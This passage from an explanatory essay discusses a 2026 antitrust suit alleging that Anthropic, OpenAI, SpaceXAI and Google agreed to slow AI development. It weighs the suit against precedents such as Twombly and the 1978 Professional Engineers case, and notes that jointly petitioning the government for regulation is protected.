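The law can also make it risky to speak. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that this was an unlawful agreement between competitors that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

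The antitrust complaint also cites *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, as a sign that the coordination began earlier, even though the signers promised nothing.

To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition. Rivals who independently do or say similar things have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. The executives' defence is that they exchanged opinions in public. The plaintiffs' best reply is that each executive said he favoured slowing down if the others did, as people do when they start to bargain. The suit is less than three months old, and the companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it.

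Good intentions might not be a defence if the companies had an agreement. In the leading case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its code of ethics had to forbid members to compete on price because competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was unsafe. Amodei seems to have seen the difficulty, since he wrote in his essay that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

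The suit poses little threat to candor about the risks themselves. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Courts have long protected such requests from antitrust claims, even when competitors make them together. An executive should consult a lawyer before saying "we will pause if you will," but a researcher who tells a legislator what the tests found is not making an agreement with a competitor.
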